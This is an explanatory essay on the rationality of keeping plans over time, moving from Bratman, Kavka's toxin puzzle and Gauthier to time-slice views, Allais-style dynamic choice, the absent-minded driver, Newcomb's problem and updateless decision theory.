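A planner can forget her plan, like the driver who turned towards her office on a Saturday. She can also remember it but no longer want to carry it out. She doesn't need a policy to do what she would now choose anyway, and following the policy looks irrational if it requires something else.

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made a similar complaint in 1956 about a version of utilitarianism, the view that people ought to do whatever produces the most good. Some utilitarians say that people should follow the rules that would do the most good if everyone followed them, rather than assess each act separately. Smart imagined someone who correctly works out that breaking such a rule this time would do more good than keeping it. He argued that obeying it anyway is "rule worship". Bratman accepts that a planner can make the same mistake, which he calls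 "policy worship", and tries to show that the diner who keeps to one glass of wine does not make it.

Policies save time and attention, but that does not answer the objection, because the diner has time to think at the table and can see what each choice would lead to.

### Three ways to face the second glass

Suppose that before dinner she values an evening with one glass at 10 and an evening with two at 6, because the second glass would ruin her work. When the waiter offers the second glass, she values an evening with one at 8 and an evening with two at 9. By the next morning her values are back to 10 and 6. She learns nothing in between, and she knows in advance that all this will happen.

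The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains how such reversals can come from discounting, which means caring less about a reward the further away it is. A constant discount factor, such as 0.9 per step, can't produce them, because each step of waiting shrinks both rewards in the same proportion. But experiments suggest that people and other animals often discount in a way that lets a small reward overtake a larger, later one as the small one gets close. Suppose the diner divides the size of each reward by one plus the number of hours until it arrives. A glass at eight has size 4, and good work at ten has size 10. At noon, the glass counts for 4 ÷ 9 = 0.44 and the work for 10 ÷ 11 = 0.91. At eight, the glass counts for 4 and the work for 10 ÷ 3 = 3.3.

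In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek compares three ways of planning for a change like this. A naive chooser, whom he calls myopic, plans whatever looks best at the time without asking whether she will carry it out. She plans before dinner to have one glass, then drinks two at the table. Her evening is worth 6 by the ranking she had before dinner and has again in the morning.

A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and adopts only plans she expects to carry out. She knows she will accept a second glass if the waiter offers it, so she does not count on stopping at one. If she can't prevent the offer, she too ends up with 6. If she can pay the waiter beforehand not to make it, she gets 10 minus the price, so she should be willing to pay up to 10 − 6 = 4. Odysseus did something similar when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens. An employee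 does the same when she joins a pension scheme she can't easily leave.

A resolute chooser plans to have one glass and refuses the second, although by then she would rather drink it. She pays nothing and gets 10.

| | Before dinner | At the table | Value by her ranking before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans one glass | Drinks two | 6 |
| Sophisticated | Pays 3 to prevent the offer | Has one, with no second on offer | 7 |
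| Resolute | Plans one glass | Refuses the second | 10 |

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed three requirements on plans, and each of these choosers breaks one. The naive chooser breaks dynamic consistency, which requires that a plan she accepts at the start still be acceptable to her when it is time to carry out the rest of it. The sophisticated chooser breaks the requirement to aim for the same outcome whether she makes all her choices at once or in stages. If she could settle the whole evening with one choice before dinner, she would take one glass and pay nothing.

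Separability requires that an agent continue with a plan only if she would choose the rest of it as a new plan from that point. The resolute chooser violates this requirement because she refuses the second glass on account of her plan, but would have taken it if she had arrived at the table without one. McClennen proved that only agents with stable preferences of the standard kind meet all three requirements, so anyone whose ranking reverses has to give up at least one.

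Giving up separability is best for the diner according to her ranking before dinner. But Smart's question arises at the table, where she is choosing 8 over 9, and it is not obvious why the earlier ranking should matter to her then.

### A prize for an intention

Refusing the second glass at least protects the evening's work, but *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case where carrying out a plan achieves nothing. A billionaire offers you a million dollars, to be paid tomorrow morning, if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will arrive hours before the time for drinking, and you are free to change your mind.

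Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you realise this tonight, you expect not to drink, and so you don't intend to. Planning to form the intention now and drop it after midnight fails for the same reason. The contract also rules out the measures a sophisticated chooser might take, such as hiring a hypnotist or signing a promise to give everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't drink.

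Kavka concluded that an intention is a disposition to act based on reasons for acting, rather than an inner performance like muttering "I will drink that toxin", and you have no reason to drink. So people can't intend to do something just because the intention would benefit them, just as they can't believe something just because the belief would benefit them. He also thought the case is confusing because we judge an intention both by its own consequences and by whether the intended act makes sense, and here the two standards conflict.

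Suppose you value the money at 100 and the illness at −10. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she will not drink, so she can't form the intention and gets 0. A resolute chooser intends to drink, does so and ends up with 90. Someone who did not think about tomorrow afternoon until it arrived could do better than either. She might sincerely intend to drink, collect the money and then not drink, which would give her 100.

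The difficulty seems to fade when the act requires very little sacrifice. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, discusses an example from the philosopher Howard Sobel, in which someone offers you a nickel now if you intend to hand over a red pencil in five minutes. Forming that intention seems easy, even though you have no more reason to hand over the pencil afterwards than to drink the toxin. Mintoff concludes that forming the intention must somehow have made the act rational. Another possible explanation is that people just don't think carefully about whether to hand over a pencil.

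### Better off than without the plan

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) retells David Hume's story of two neighbouring farmers with a similar problem. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and the other's a week later. Both would do better if they harvested together. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and he does not care what happens to his neighbour. Once he has received help, he has nothing to gain by returning it. The neighbour knows this, so he does not help.

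Suppose the first farmer's harvest is worth 5 to him if he works alone and 10 if he has help, and returning the help would leave him 3 worse off. He would be glad to give a sincere assurance that he will return it, since he would end up with 7 instead of 5. Gauthier assumes that he is a poor liar and that his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, so a false assurance wouldn't convince the neighbour. But if the farmer at each moment does whatever is best for him from then on, he knows he won't return the help, so he can't sincerely say that he will.

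Gauthier concludes that the farmer is wrong to deliberate this way. He argues that we should judge a way of deliberating by its whole effect on how well a person's life goes, including the actions it makes possible. A farmer who would return the help can give the assurance, so he has a choice the other farmer lacks.

This doesn't commit Gauthier to keeping every promise. His test compares carrying out a commitment with never having made it. Suppose a man promises to meet someone come what may, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. Keeping the promise would leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so it is rational for him to stay at home. But suppose he offers $100 for something that is worth $120 to him and that its owner would have sold for $50. Paying leaves him $20 better off than if he had made no offer. He can't refuse to pay on the ground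 that he should have offered less, because nobody would deal with a buyer who paid only when he still approved of his own offer.

By this test it is rational to drink the toxin, because 90 is better than 0. In the wine example, the result depends on which ranking the diner uses. Before dinner, she expects 10 if she keeps the policy and 6 if she never adopts one. At the table, she values keeping it at 8 and the evening she would have had without it at 9, so by this test she need not keep it. Gauthier says that her aim is for her life to go as well as possible. That may favour the ranking she had before dinner, but she needs another reason to use it at the table.

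The main objection is that by the time someone drinks the toxin, drinking it can do her no good. She may benefit from being someone who would drink, but it does not follow that drinking is rational. Sobel compared Gauthier's view to magic, because on that view an intention makes the act rational "just like that". Gauthier replies that his critics treat action too much like belief. Beliefs can be judged by whether they are true, however people arrive at them, but he sees no reason to judge single acts by a similar standard that is independent of the best way of deliberating.

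This reply keeps success as the standard for judging ways of deliberating, and the philosopher David Velleman objects to that too. As Verbeek explains his argument, someone who picks a method of choosing by its results is already using a method of choosing, and the dispute is about whether that method is correct.

### What she will think in the morning

Bratman thinks the diner should refuse the wine and Kavka's character should not drink the toxin. In his 1999 essay *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, he proposed a test of regret. Other things being equal, a person who would now prefer to abandon her plan should still keep to it if she would later be glad she had and sorry if she had not.

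The diner passes this test because in the morning she will again value one glass at 10 and two at 6. Someone who plans to drink the toxin should abandon her plan, since drinking it would make her ill for nothing and she would wish she hadn't.

Bratman also explains why this is not policy worship. He holds only that the diner needs a reason to depart from her policy. Normally, ranking another option higher is reason enough, because people base most of their policies on such rankings. Her ranking at the table is not enough, because she knows she would regret acting on it. A planner cares about that regret because she identifies with her future self, who will look back on what she did.

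Someone who expects to use the regret test knows tonight that she will not drink the toxin tomorrow. Alberts points out in *Bratman on Intending* that she then can't intend to drink it, so the scanner finds no intention and she does not get the money. She gets 0, while Gauthier's planner gets 90.

Another difficulty is that regret can depend on when someone looks back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Massimo, who loves massages and, like most people, cares more about future pleasures than past ones. Suppose he can have an hour's massage on Monday or half an hour on Friday. If he chooses Monday, then on Wednesday he will have no massage to look forward to and will wish he had chosen Friday. If Wednesday's regret counts, then by the test he should give up the longer massage. But by Saturday, when either massage would be in the past, he would be glad to have had the longer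 one.

Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, holds that the time to look back on a plan is normally part of the plan, which extends to a point when the person will reflect on how it went. Massimo's choice is between Monday and Friday, so Saturday seems a fairer time to ask than Wednesday. Bratman also allows that regret is sometimes misguided. But a policy of one glass at dinner has no end date, so it doesn't include a time to look back. The diner may be glad of the policy every morning and still wish, at seventy, that she had stayed longer at the table with her friends.

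### Leaving the question closed

Richard Holton, in his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), tries to avoid the comparison between 8 and 9. He calls an intention a resolution if its purpose is to withstand later temptation, and he thinks weakness of will is giving up resolutions too readily. The diner knows that if she reconsiders at the table, she will decide to drink, so she has good reason to develop a habit of not reconsidering. She can look at the wine, and even remind herself why she made the resolution, without treating the matter as undecided.

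Smart's complaint about someone who has done the calculation and ignores the answer doesn't apply to Holton's diner, because she hasn't done the calculation and it is reasonable for her not to.

But people often reopen the question. A friend at the table may ask her why she can't have another glass just this once, and she may think about it honestly and conclude that she would rather have one. Holton can say she should not have reconsidered, but that doesn't help her decide what to do now. Bratman believes many real temptations are like this, and he wants to explain how someone can reconsider a resolution and still rationally keep it.

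### Does the earlier decision count at all?

Hinchman (2017) criticises both Holton and Bratman, and describes the difficulty behind all these proposals. If a person would abandon an intention on reconsidering it, it is hard to see why her outlook when she acts should not determine what is rational for her then. His answer is that someone who forms an intention expects to get caught up in a story about herself, which will lead her to act on the intention when the time comes.

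Other philosophers accept that only her present outlook matters. Brian Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* treats a person's time-slices, meaning the person as she is at each moment, much like different people. Hedden argues that the attitudes she ought to have at one time do not depend directly on her attitudes at other times, and that her beliefs about her own past and future attitudes should play the same role as her beliefs about other people's.

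That paper is about belief, and one of its examples is a physicist called Frank who changes his mind all day about how to interpret quantum mechanics. Hedden compares him with physicists at a conference who each hold a different interpretation. We tend to think that Frank is irrational and that they need not be. Hedden's explanation is that the physicists may have different evidence, which justifies different beliefs. But Frank has the same evidence at lunch as at breakfast, so it can't justify both of his opinions. His mistake is believing what his evidence doesn't support, and he makes no further mistake by disagreeing with his earlier self.

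Hedden also imagines a machine that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and builds an exact copy in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the woman. But if the Los Angeles copy learns something new, we can work out what she should believe from her present evidence without settling that question.

Hedden's later book extends the view to action. Lenman's *Reasons without Humans* quotes the book's claim that "All requirements of rationality are synchronic", meaning they concern a person's state at a single time. Sarah Moss has defended a similar view, on which no norm of rationality is essentially about how a person's states at different times fit together.

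Suppose, as in the example of the copies, that a copy of the diner with the same memories and tastes sits down to dinner. Whether she should accept a second glass does not seem to depend on whether she is the person who made the resolution. She remembers the resolution and expects to regret the glass, and both can matter because they are part of her present state of mind. But on this view, it makes no difference that the resolution was her own. She should treat it like advice from a friend who thought about the question that afternoon. She should take the advice, and perhaps stop valuing two glasses at 9, if the friend was a better judge of how much the work matters, but she can ignore it if the friend simply likes wine less than she does.

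Defenders of time-slices can still criticise the naive diner's afternoon planning, since she could have predicted what she would do and paid the waiter, but they can't criticise her for breaking her resolution. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* treats a person at two different times as two decision-makers with different evidence, and so questions whether rationality requires consistency over time. If he is right, the naive diner's getting 6 instead of 10 does not show that she chose irrationally at the table.

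Long projects are harder to explain on the time-slice view. *Reasons without Persons*, a review of Hedden's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that a student who wants a degree has to choose a subject and stick to it long enough to complete the courses. If she values several subjects and can't rank them, she might change every term for a reason that seems good at the time, and never graduate. Someone who accepts the time-slice view must accept that she may have been rational throughout.

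*A Reply to the Synchronist* argues that Hedden has not ruled out norms for processes such as reasoning. Reasoning takes time, and we can criticise how a person moves from one thought to the next as well as what she thinks at each moment. A defender of time-slice rationality can answer that good reasoning is simply reasoning that tends to lead people to the attitudes they should have at each moment. If so, norms for reasoning depend on norms for single moments, and a past decision still has no authority of its own.

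### Acting together with oneself

Bratman also compares a person at different times to different people, but to people who are working together, such as the generations who build a cathedral. The first builders expect others to continue their work, and the later builders fit their plans to what the first ones left. The first builders can influence the later ones but not the reverse, and the same is true of a person's morning and evening.

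Bratman finds a similar pattern in individual plans. In the morning, the diner intends to refuse the second glass by acting on the intention she will have that evening. In the evening, she refuses it to follow through on her decision. He describes her as acting "together" with herself, though only metaphorically, since there is one agent. He prefers this metaphor to McClennen's idea of a fair bargain between earlier and later selves. In a real bargain, each party can respond if the other breaks it, but the diner's morning self will not be there at dinner to respond.

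He applies this to a young man described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French to fight. The young man values both and can't weigh one against the other. If he decides to stay and later changes his mind, each decision expresses something he cares about, so at each time he may be governing himself. But nothing connects the decisions in the way that a plan would, so he governs himself less over time than if he had kept to the first one. (He may still have a broader plan that survives the change, such as a plan to respect his duties of loyalty.)

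This describes what the diner loses by drinking, but she may not care about that. Bratman therefore suggests that planners usually have the end of governing their own lives over time. If this end adds 2 to the value of refusing, then at the table refusing is worth 8 + 2 = 10 and drinking is worth 9, so she can keep her resolution without acting against what she values at that moment. If it adds only 0.5, refusing is worth 8.5 and she drinks. Bratman accepts that other ends can outweigh this one.

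He considers and rejects simpler ends that would have the same effect. The diner might value steadfastness for its own sake, but he thinks this would be little more than a liking for tidiness. She might also want her past efforts not to go to waste, but she made this resolution only that morning and has put no effort into it.

If someone cares enough about governing her life over time, that might outweigh the illness and give her a reason to drink the toxin. Bratman does not want whether she should drink to depend on how much she happens to care. He therefore holds that a choice counts as governing her life over time only if it also fits with how she will see it at the end of the plan. She will regret drinking the toxin, so drinking it does not count, however much she cares about governing her life over time.

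This reply moves Bratman closer to Hedden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has moved away from the idea that rational people sometimes act against their current preferences, and now suggests that in such cases they may be under rational pressure to change those preferences. The diner's end is part of her present state of mind, so a defender of time-slices can agree that she should refuse the wine. But Bratman has to accept that this argument gives a diner no reason to refuse if she doesn't care enough about governing her life over time.

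### Actions that take a year

Sergio Tenenbaum agrees with Hedden that a past decision need not have special authority, but he does not assess people moment by moment. With Diana Raffman, he described someone who takes a break from writing an important memo to browse the web. No single extra second of browsing will stop her finishing the memo, but if she browses for long enough, she will run out of time.

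The philosopher Warren Quinn invented a more extreme case. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can't permanently move back down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each time he would rather take the money. At the top setting he would have $10 million and be in such pain that he would prefer to be back at 0 with nothing.

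Bratman would advise the man to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it, since he will regret adjusting his plan every week. Tenenbaum and Raffman think he does not need such a plan. His goal of avoiding extreme pain permits him to stop at many points, even though one more step would be better at that moment. To be rational, he only has to stop at one of them in good time. It need not matter whether he stops at setting 60 or 70, or whether he chose the setting beforehand.

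Tenenbaum developed this into a general theory in *Rational Powers in Action* (2020). Writing a book is an action that takes months, and he assesses how well a person pursues it over the whole period. If she never finishes because each day she preferred to do something else, she has failed at something she was trying to do, even if no single day made the difference. On Hedden's view, this counts as a failure only if she also made a mistake at some particular moment. Bratman quotes Tenenbaum's related remark that a synchronic norm need not be a norm for time-slices. A requirement may apply to a short stretch of time, and a person may violate it even if we can't say at which moment she did.

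On this account, if the diner's real goal is to get enough done in a year, she may have the second glass tonight, as long as she refuses often enough on other nights. The glass ruins one evening's work, but no single evening decides whether she reaches that goal. Tenenbaum must then accept that she makes no mistake tonight just by breaking her resolution, and that she can give the same defence tomorrow. If she gives it every night, he can criticise how she spent the year. Bratman can criticise what she did tonight, provided that she cares enough about governing her own life and will regret the drink in the morning.

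## Should decision theory assess acts or whole strategies?

Tenenbaum judges a year of the diner's evenings together, while Hedden judges her at each moment. Decision theorists disagree in a similar way about how to solve a decision tree. An agent can choose a whole strategy at the start and carry it out, or it can choose an act at each node when it gets there. The two procedures gave different answers for the diner because her ranking changed during dinner, but they can also differ for agents whose values never change.

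### Solving a tree in two ways

Suppose a woman will check the weather on Saturday morning and then go to the beach or a museum. There is a 60 per cent chance of sun. She values the beach at 10 in the sun and 0 in the rain, and the museum at 6 in any weather. She has four strategies.

| Strategy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Beach in any weather | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Museum in any weather | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 6 = 6 |
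| Beach in sun, museum in rain | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 |
| Museum in sun, beach in rain | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.6 |

If she chooses a strategy on Friday, she will pick the one worth 8.4. If she waits until Saturday and compares only the acts available then, she will go to the beach if it is sunny (10 against 6) and to the museum if it rains (6 against 0), so she does the same thing either way.

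In a longer decision tree, an agent that chooses act by act starts with the last nodes, works out what it would do there, and uses the answers to assess earlier nodes. This method, called backward induction, requires far fewer comparisons than assessing whole strategies. With ten separate situations and two acts in each, there are 1,024 strategies to compare, but only ten pairs of acts.

The procedures agree because the expected utility of a strategy is a sum, with one term for sun and one for rain, and what she does in the rain affects only the rain term. Improving one entry in the strategy can't make another worse, so the best strategy consists of the best acts. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, gives the standard conditions for this agreement: the agent maximises expected utility, revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule when it learns something, and keeps the same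 attitude to risk. An act that is best when the agent reaches a node is then also best when judged from any earlier node. The reverse holds only for nodes that the agent has some chance of reaching. If it never rains where the woman lives, planning to go to the beach in the rain doesn't lower her strategy's expected utility.

In the example, she can also tell sun from rain, so each entry applies at only one node. The weather does not depend on how she would respond to it.

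### A lottery with a choice in the middle

The economist Maurice Allais asked people to make two choices between lotteries. The first was between 1 million for certain and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second was between an 11 per cent chance of 1 million and a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, each with nothing otherwise. Most people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of 5 million in the second.

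No set of utilities justifies both choices, as Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, explains in a review of this literature. Writing u for utility and counting money in millions, someone who maximises expected utility and prefers the certain million must have

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0).

Taking 0.89 u(1) from both sides and adding 0.89 u(0) gives

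0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0).

So that person should also prefer the 11 per cent chance of 1 million.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa turned these lotteries into a decision tree. A woman draws a ball from an urn that holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the ball is orange, she gets nothing. If it is white, she chooses between a certain million and a 10/11 chance of 5 million. At 8.55 she announces what she will choose if the ball is white, at 9.00 she draws, and at 9.05 she chooses.

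At 8.55, planning to gamble gives her a 0.11 × 10/11 = 10 per cent chance of 5 million, and planning to play safe gives her an 11 per cent chance of 1 million. If she has the common preferences, she announces that she will gamble. Then she draws a white ball. She must now choose between a certain million and a gamble with a 1 in 11 risk of winning nothing, and she may well prefer the million, even though she has learned only something she knew she might learn.

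The common preferences don't guarantee that she will switch in this tree, because she might still prefer the gamble at 9.05. But then she would switch in a second tree, where an orange ball pays 1 million. At 8.55, playing safe in that tree guarantees her a million, so she announces that she will play safe, but at 9.05 she gambles. She therefore goes back on her plan in one of the two trees, whichever option she prefers once she holds a white ball.

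Switching plans partway through can leave a person worse off whatever happens, as an example that Lotito takes from McClennen shows. A woman can have a ticket that pays $2,401 with a 34 per cent chance and $1 otherwise, or she can enter a draw. The draw gives her a 66 per cent chance of nothing and a 34 per cent chance of choosing between $2,400 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $2,500. If she plans to gamble, the draw gives her a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 overall. She prefers that to the ticket, so she enters. But if she gets through, she takes the certain $2,400. Her switch has turned the draw into a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 and nothing otherwise, which is a dollar less than the ticket would have paid in either case.

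### Does the ball she did not draw matter?

Such cases support expected utility if a rational person should be able to plan ahead and then choose freely at each node without contradicting herself. *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (Hammond, 1988) turned this idea into a proof. Hammond began from the principle that people should value acts by their consequences, which he called "almost unquestioned" (quoted by the philosopher Isaac Levi). He also required what McClennen calls separability, which means that a person must treat the rest of a tree as a new tree. It follows that she can rank all her options consistently and that her ranking satisfies independence, which means that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the alternative prize is the same in both. If we also assume that her preferences contain no sudden jumps, they must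 follow expected utility.

The theorem shows that anyone with Allais's preferences has to give something up, but it doesn't show what. In his 1989 reply, the economist Mark Machina gave up separability. On his view, the woman with the white ball has already run an 89 per cent risk of getting nothing. That risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", so it can still affect what she should do even though it is over. She therefore still compares a 10 per cent chance of 5 million with an 11 per cent chance of 1 million, as she did at 8.55, and gambles.

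McClennen's resolute chooser (1990) also gambles. Lotito treats Machina's and McClennen's solutions as substantially equivalent, but Machina changes how the woman evaluates her options at 9.05, while McClennen has her act on her earlier resolve.

In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them. She tosses the coin and her daughter wins. Her son points out that she still prefers tossing a coin to handing the treat to one child, so she should toss it again. She replies that he has had his chance. Her reply makes good sense, and it relies on the fact that he could have won the toss, although he didn't.

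Hammond's defenders can accept what the mother says and still keep his principle. She wants one child to get the treat after a fair toss, so the toss is part of the consequence. They can treat Allais's example the same way. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may feel much worse than getting nothing in a lottery that usually pays nothing, and if these are different consequences, the common choices no longer conflict with expected utility. But if any difference in what might have happened can make a different consequence, the principle no longer rules anything out. The woman at 9.05 has a harder case to make than the mother, because it is not clear what she would be treating fairly.

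The conflict does not depend on known probabilities. In an example from Siniscalchi, an urn has 90 balls, of which 30 are amber and the other 60 are blue or green in unknown proportions. One ball is drawn, and an agent wins a prize of 1 if it is green. Otherwise the agent learns that it isn't green and must bet on amber or blue for the same prize. Suppose the agent judges each option by the worst possible mixture of balls. At the start, a plan to bet on blue is worth 2/3, because it wins if the ball is green or blue, and 60 of the 90 balls are, whatever the mixture. A plan to bet on amber is worth only 1/3, because there may be no green balls, which leaves 30 winning balls. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't green, the chance of amber is at least 1/3, but there may be no blue balls at all, so it bets on amber.

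An agent that foresees this can't count on getting the 2/3. If another option is worth 1/2, it takes that instead, although it would prefer to enter the game and bet on blue. Such an agent may turn down free information, because the information would lead it to depart from the plan. Siniscalchi argues that this behavior, which economists often call a paradox, makes sense once we consider the agent's preferences over whole trees as well as over lotteries. The agent would prefer a tree without the option of betting on amber.

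### A driver who does not know which junction he has reached

Someone who maximises expected utility avoids all these reversals, but may still face a conflict if one entry in the strategy applies at two nodes. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver whose route home has two junctions. Leaving the road at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The junctions look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Poor memory need not be the cause, since, as Piccione and Rubinstein note, a driver may also fail to work out that he is at, say, the seventeenth exit.

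If he can't randomise, he has only two strategies. Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, so he sets out planning to continue. When he reaches a junction, he reasons that his plan takes him past both, so he is equally likely to be at either. Leaving is then worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, and continuing is worth 1. He now wants to leave, even though nothing has happened that he didn't expect.

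But if he accepts this reasoning now, he would also have accepted it at the first junction. He would have left there and never reached the second, so he must be at the first junction now, where leaving is worth 0. He should therefore continue, but if he would continue at every junction, the argument for leaving applies again.

Suppose now that he can use a random device and continues with probability p at each junction. He reaches the second exit and takes it with probability p(1 − p), and passes both with probability p². His strategy is worth

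4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this expression, 4 − 6p, is zero when p = 2/3, so the best strategy is to continue two times in three. Its expected value is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that he has no reason to abandon this strategy on the road. At a junction he decides only what to do there, and he should treat what he does at the other junction as settled. He always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two times in three, so the odds that this is the first are 1 to 2/3, which makes its probability 3/5. Leaving now is worth

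3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.

If he is at the first junction and continues, he will leave at the second one time in three and get 4, and otherwise get 1, which averages 2. If he is at the second and continues, he gets 1. Continuing now is therefore worth

3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

Since the acts are equally good, he can use his random device as planned. If he continued more than 2/3 of the time, leaving would be better, as it was for the driver who always continued. If he continued less often, continuing would be better.

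In this example, a driver who assesses single acts and expects to reason the same way at both junctions arrives at the best strategy. With different rewards he might not. Suppose leaving at the first junction is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and passing both is worth 2. A driver who always leaves gets 1. At the junction he has no reason to continue, because he expects to leave at the next one and get 0. Always continuing would give him 2, but he can discover this only by comparing strategies. Aumann and his colleagues accept that an absent-minded driver can coordinate his choices at different junctions only before he sets out.

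Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that he must treat his conduct at the other junction as settled. If he changes his mind here, he might expect to do the same at the next junction, since his circumstances will be the same. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would lead him to regard the change as a single event. Suppose he assumes instead that whatever probability he picks now will also apply at any later junction. If his plan was to continue with probability 2/3, he would now want to continue with probability only 1/3. The only plan he would not want to revise is to leave with probability 5/9, which is worth about 1.19 at the start, less than the 4/3 that the original plan is worth. Whether the two procedures agree therefore depends on what an agent at a node thinks it is deciding.

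### Why is the trip worth more on the road?

The driver also values the trip at 4/3 (about 1.33) before he sets out but at 1.6 when he reaches a junction, even though he was certain to reach one. Grove and Halpern, whom Piccione and Rubinstein discuss, point out that he would have considered 4/3 a fair offer to give up the trip before he started but would refuse it on the road.

The reason is that trips with two junctions count twice when he averages over junctions. These are the trips that end with 4 or 1, while a trip that ends with 0 has only one junction. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion paper by Aumann and his colleagues, shows how this can affect bets. The passenger's route ends at A half the time, after one stop, and at B or C a quarter of the time each, after two stops. At every stop somebody offers a ticket that costs $30 and pays $100 if the route ends at C. A single ticket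 bought at the start is worth only $25, so the passenger would refuse it. But someone who can't tell the stops apart and buys a ticket at each one makes an average of

½ × (−30) + ¼ × (−60) + ¼ × (200 − 60) = $5.

The ticket is a bad buy at the first stop but a good buy at the second, where the chance of ending at C is one half. So the passenger can sensibly refuse it at the first stop and accept it at the second without changing any plan. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* similarly holds that the driver's evaluation changes on the road and seems to give him a reason to abandon his strategy, but that there is no real danger he will do so.

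### When somebody predicts the choice

In some puzzles, unlike the driver's, what an agent would do in one situation affects what it finds in another. The best known is Newcomb's problem. In Drescher's version, a benefactor offers a woman a transparent box containing $1,000 and a large opaque box. She can take both boxes or only the large one. The benefactor has already run a very accurate simulation of her, and has put $1 million in the large box if the simulation showed that she would take it alone.

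In Drescher's variant both boxes are transparent. In the simulation, she sees $1 million in the large box. If she would then take only that box, the benefactor puts $1 million in the real one, and otherwise leaves it empty. Her strategy must therefore specify what she does if she sees the large box full and what she does if she sees it empty.

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | What she gets |
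|---|---|---|
| Take it alone | Take both | $1,000,000 |
| Take it alone | Take it alone | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 |
| Take both | Take it alone | $0 |

A person who assesses strategies will take only the large box, even when she can see the million in it. If she assesses acts by what they cause, she will take both boxes, because that would give her $1,001,000 and nothing she does now can empty the large one. But an agent that reasons this way never finds the million, because the simulation shows what it would do and the benefactor leaves the large box empty.

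An imperfect predictor gives a similar result. If the simulation is right 99 per cent of the time, someone who would take the full box alone, but both boxes if the large one is empty, gets an average of 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. Someone who always takes both gets an average of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000. A few people who take both boxes get $1,001,000, which never happens with a perfect predictor. The neighbour of Gauthier's farmer was roughly this kind of predictor, a good but fallible judge of sincerity.

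Drescher defends taking only the full box while letting the woman assess single acts instead of choosing a strategy. He thinks his "would be-if" relation can connect an act with things it does not cause. For example, if somebody in a deterministic world raises a hand, the state of that world a billion years ago must have been one that leads to the raised hand. If the hand had stayed down, the distant past would have been different. In the same way, if the woman took both boxes, the simulation would have shown this and the large box would be empty, even though she can see the money in it. Drescher calls the conclusion "shockingly counter-intuitive" and says a short talk can't establish it.

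What to suppose when considering an act is a separate question from whether to assess acts or strategies. Someone could accept Drescher's relation and still consider one act at a time. The next puzzle shows why assessing acts one at a time may not be enough.

### Two copies with different numbers

Wei Dai, who discussed the driver in an online post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, imagined an experimenter who makes a perfect copy of a person. One of the two sees the number 1 and the other sees the number 2. Each has to press button A or button B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they press different buttons and nothing if they press the same one.

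The person who sees the number 1 gains nothing by comparing A with B. Either button is right if the other copy presses the opposite one, and nothing in the situation suggests which one the other copy will press. Since the copies think alike, both may choose A because it comes first in the alphabet.

If they compare strategies instead, they have four to consider. Pressing A on both numbers or B on both numbers earns nothing. The strategies "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" each earn $10, and the copies can now break the tie by alphabetical order. Their similarity, which was a problem when each chose an act, now leads both to pick "A on 1, B on 2". Each then looks up its own number and presses the button the strategy assigns to it.

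Without their numbers, the copies would be like the driver at two identical junctions, with one entry for both, and could do no better than press a button at random and win half the time. Piccione and Rubinstein mention that if two separate agents controlled the driver's junctions, one could always leave and the other always continue, which would be worth 2 on average if each were equally likely to come first. The driver can't do this because he can't tell which agent he is.

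### Paying for a coin that has already landed

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. In the version he adopted after considering the copies, the agent ranks complete strategies by their expected utility, using the probabilities it had before it observed anything. It then takes the action that the best strategy prescribes for what it has observed. The agent can therefore respond differently to every observation. It is "updateless" only in that it doesn't use its observations to decide which strategy is best.

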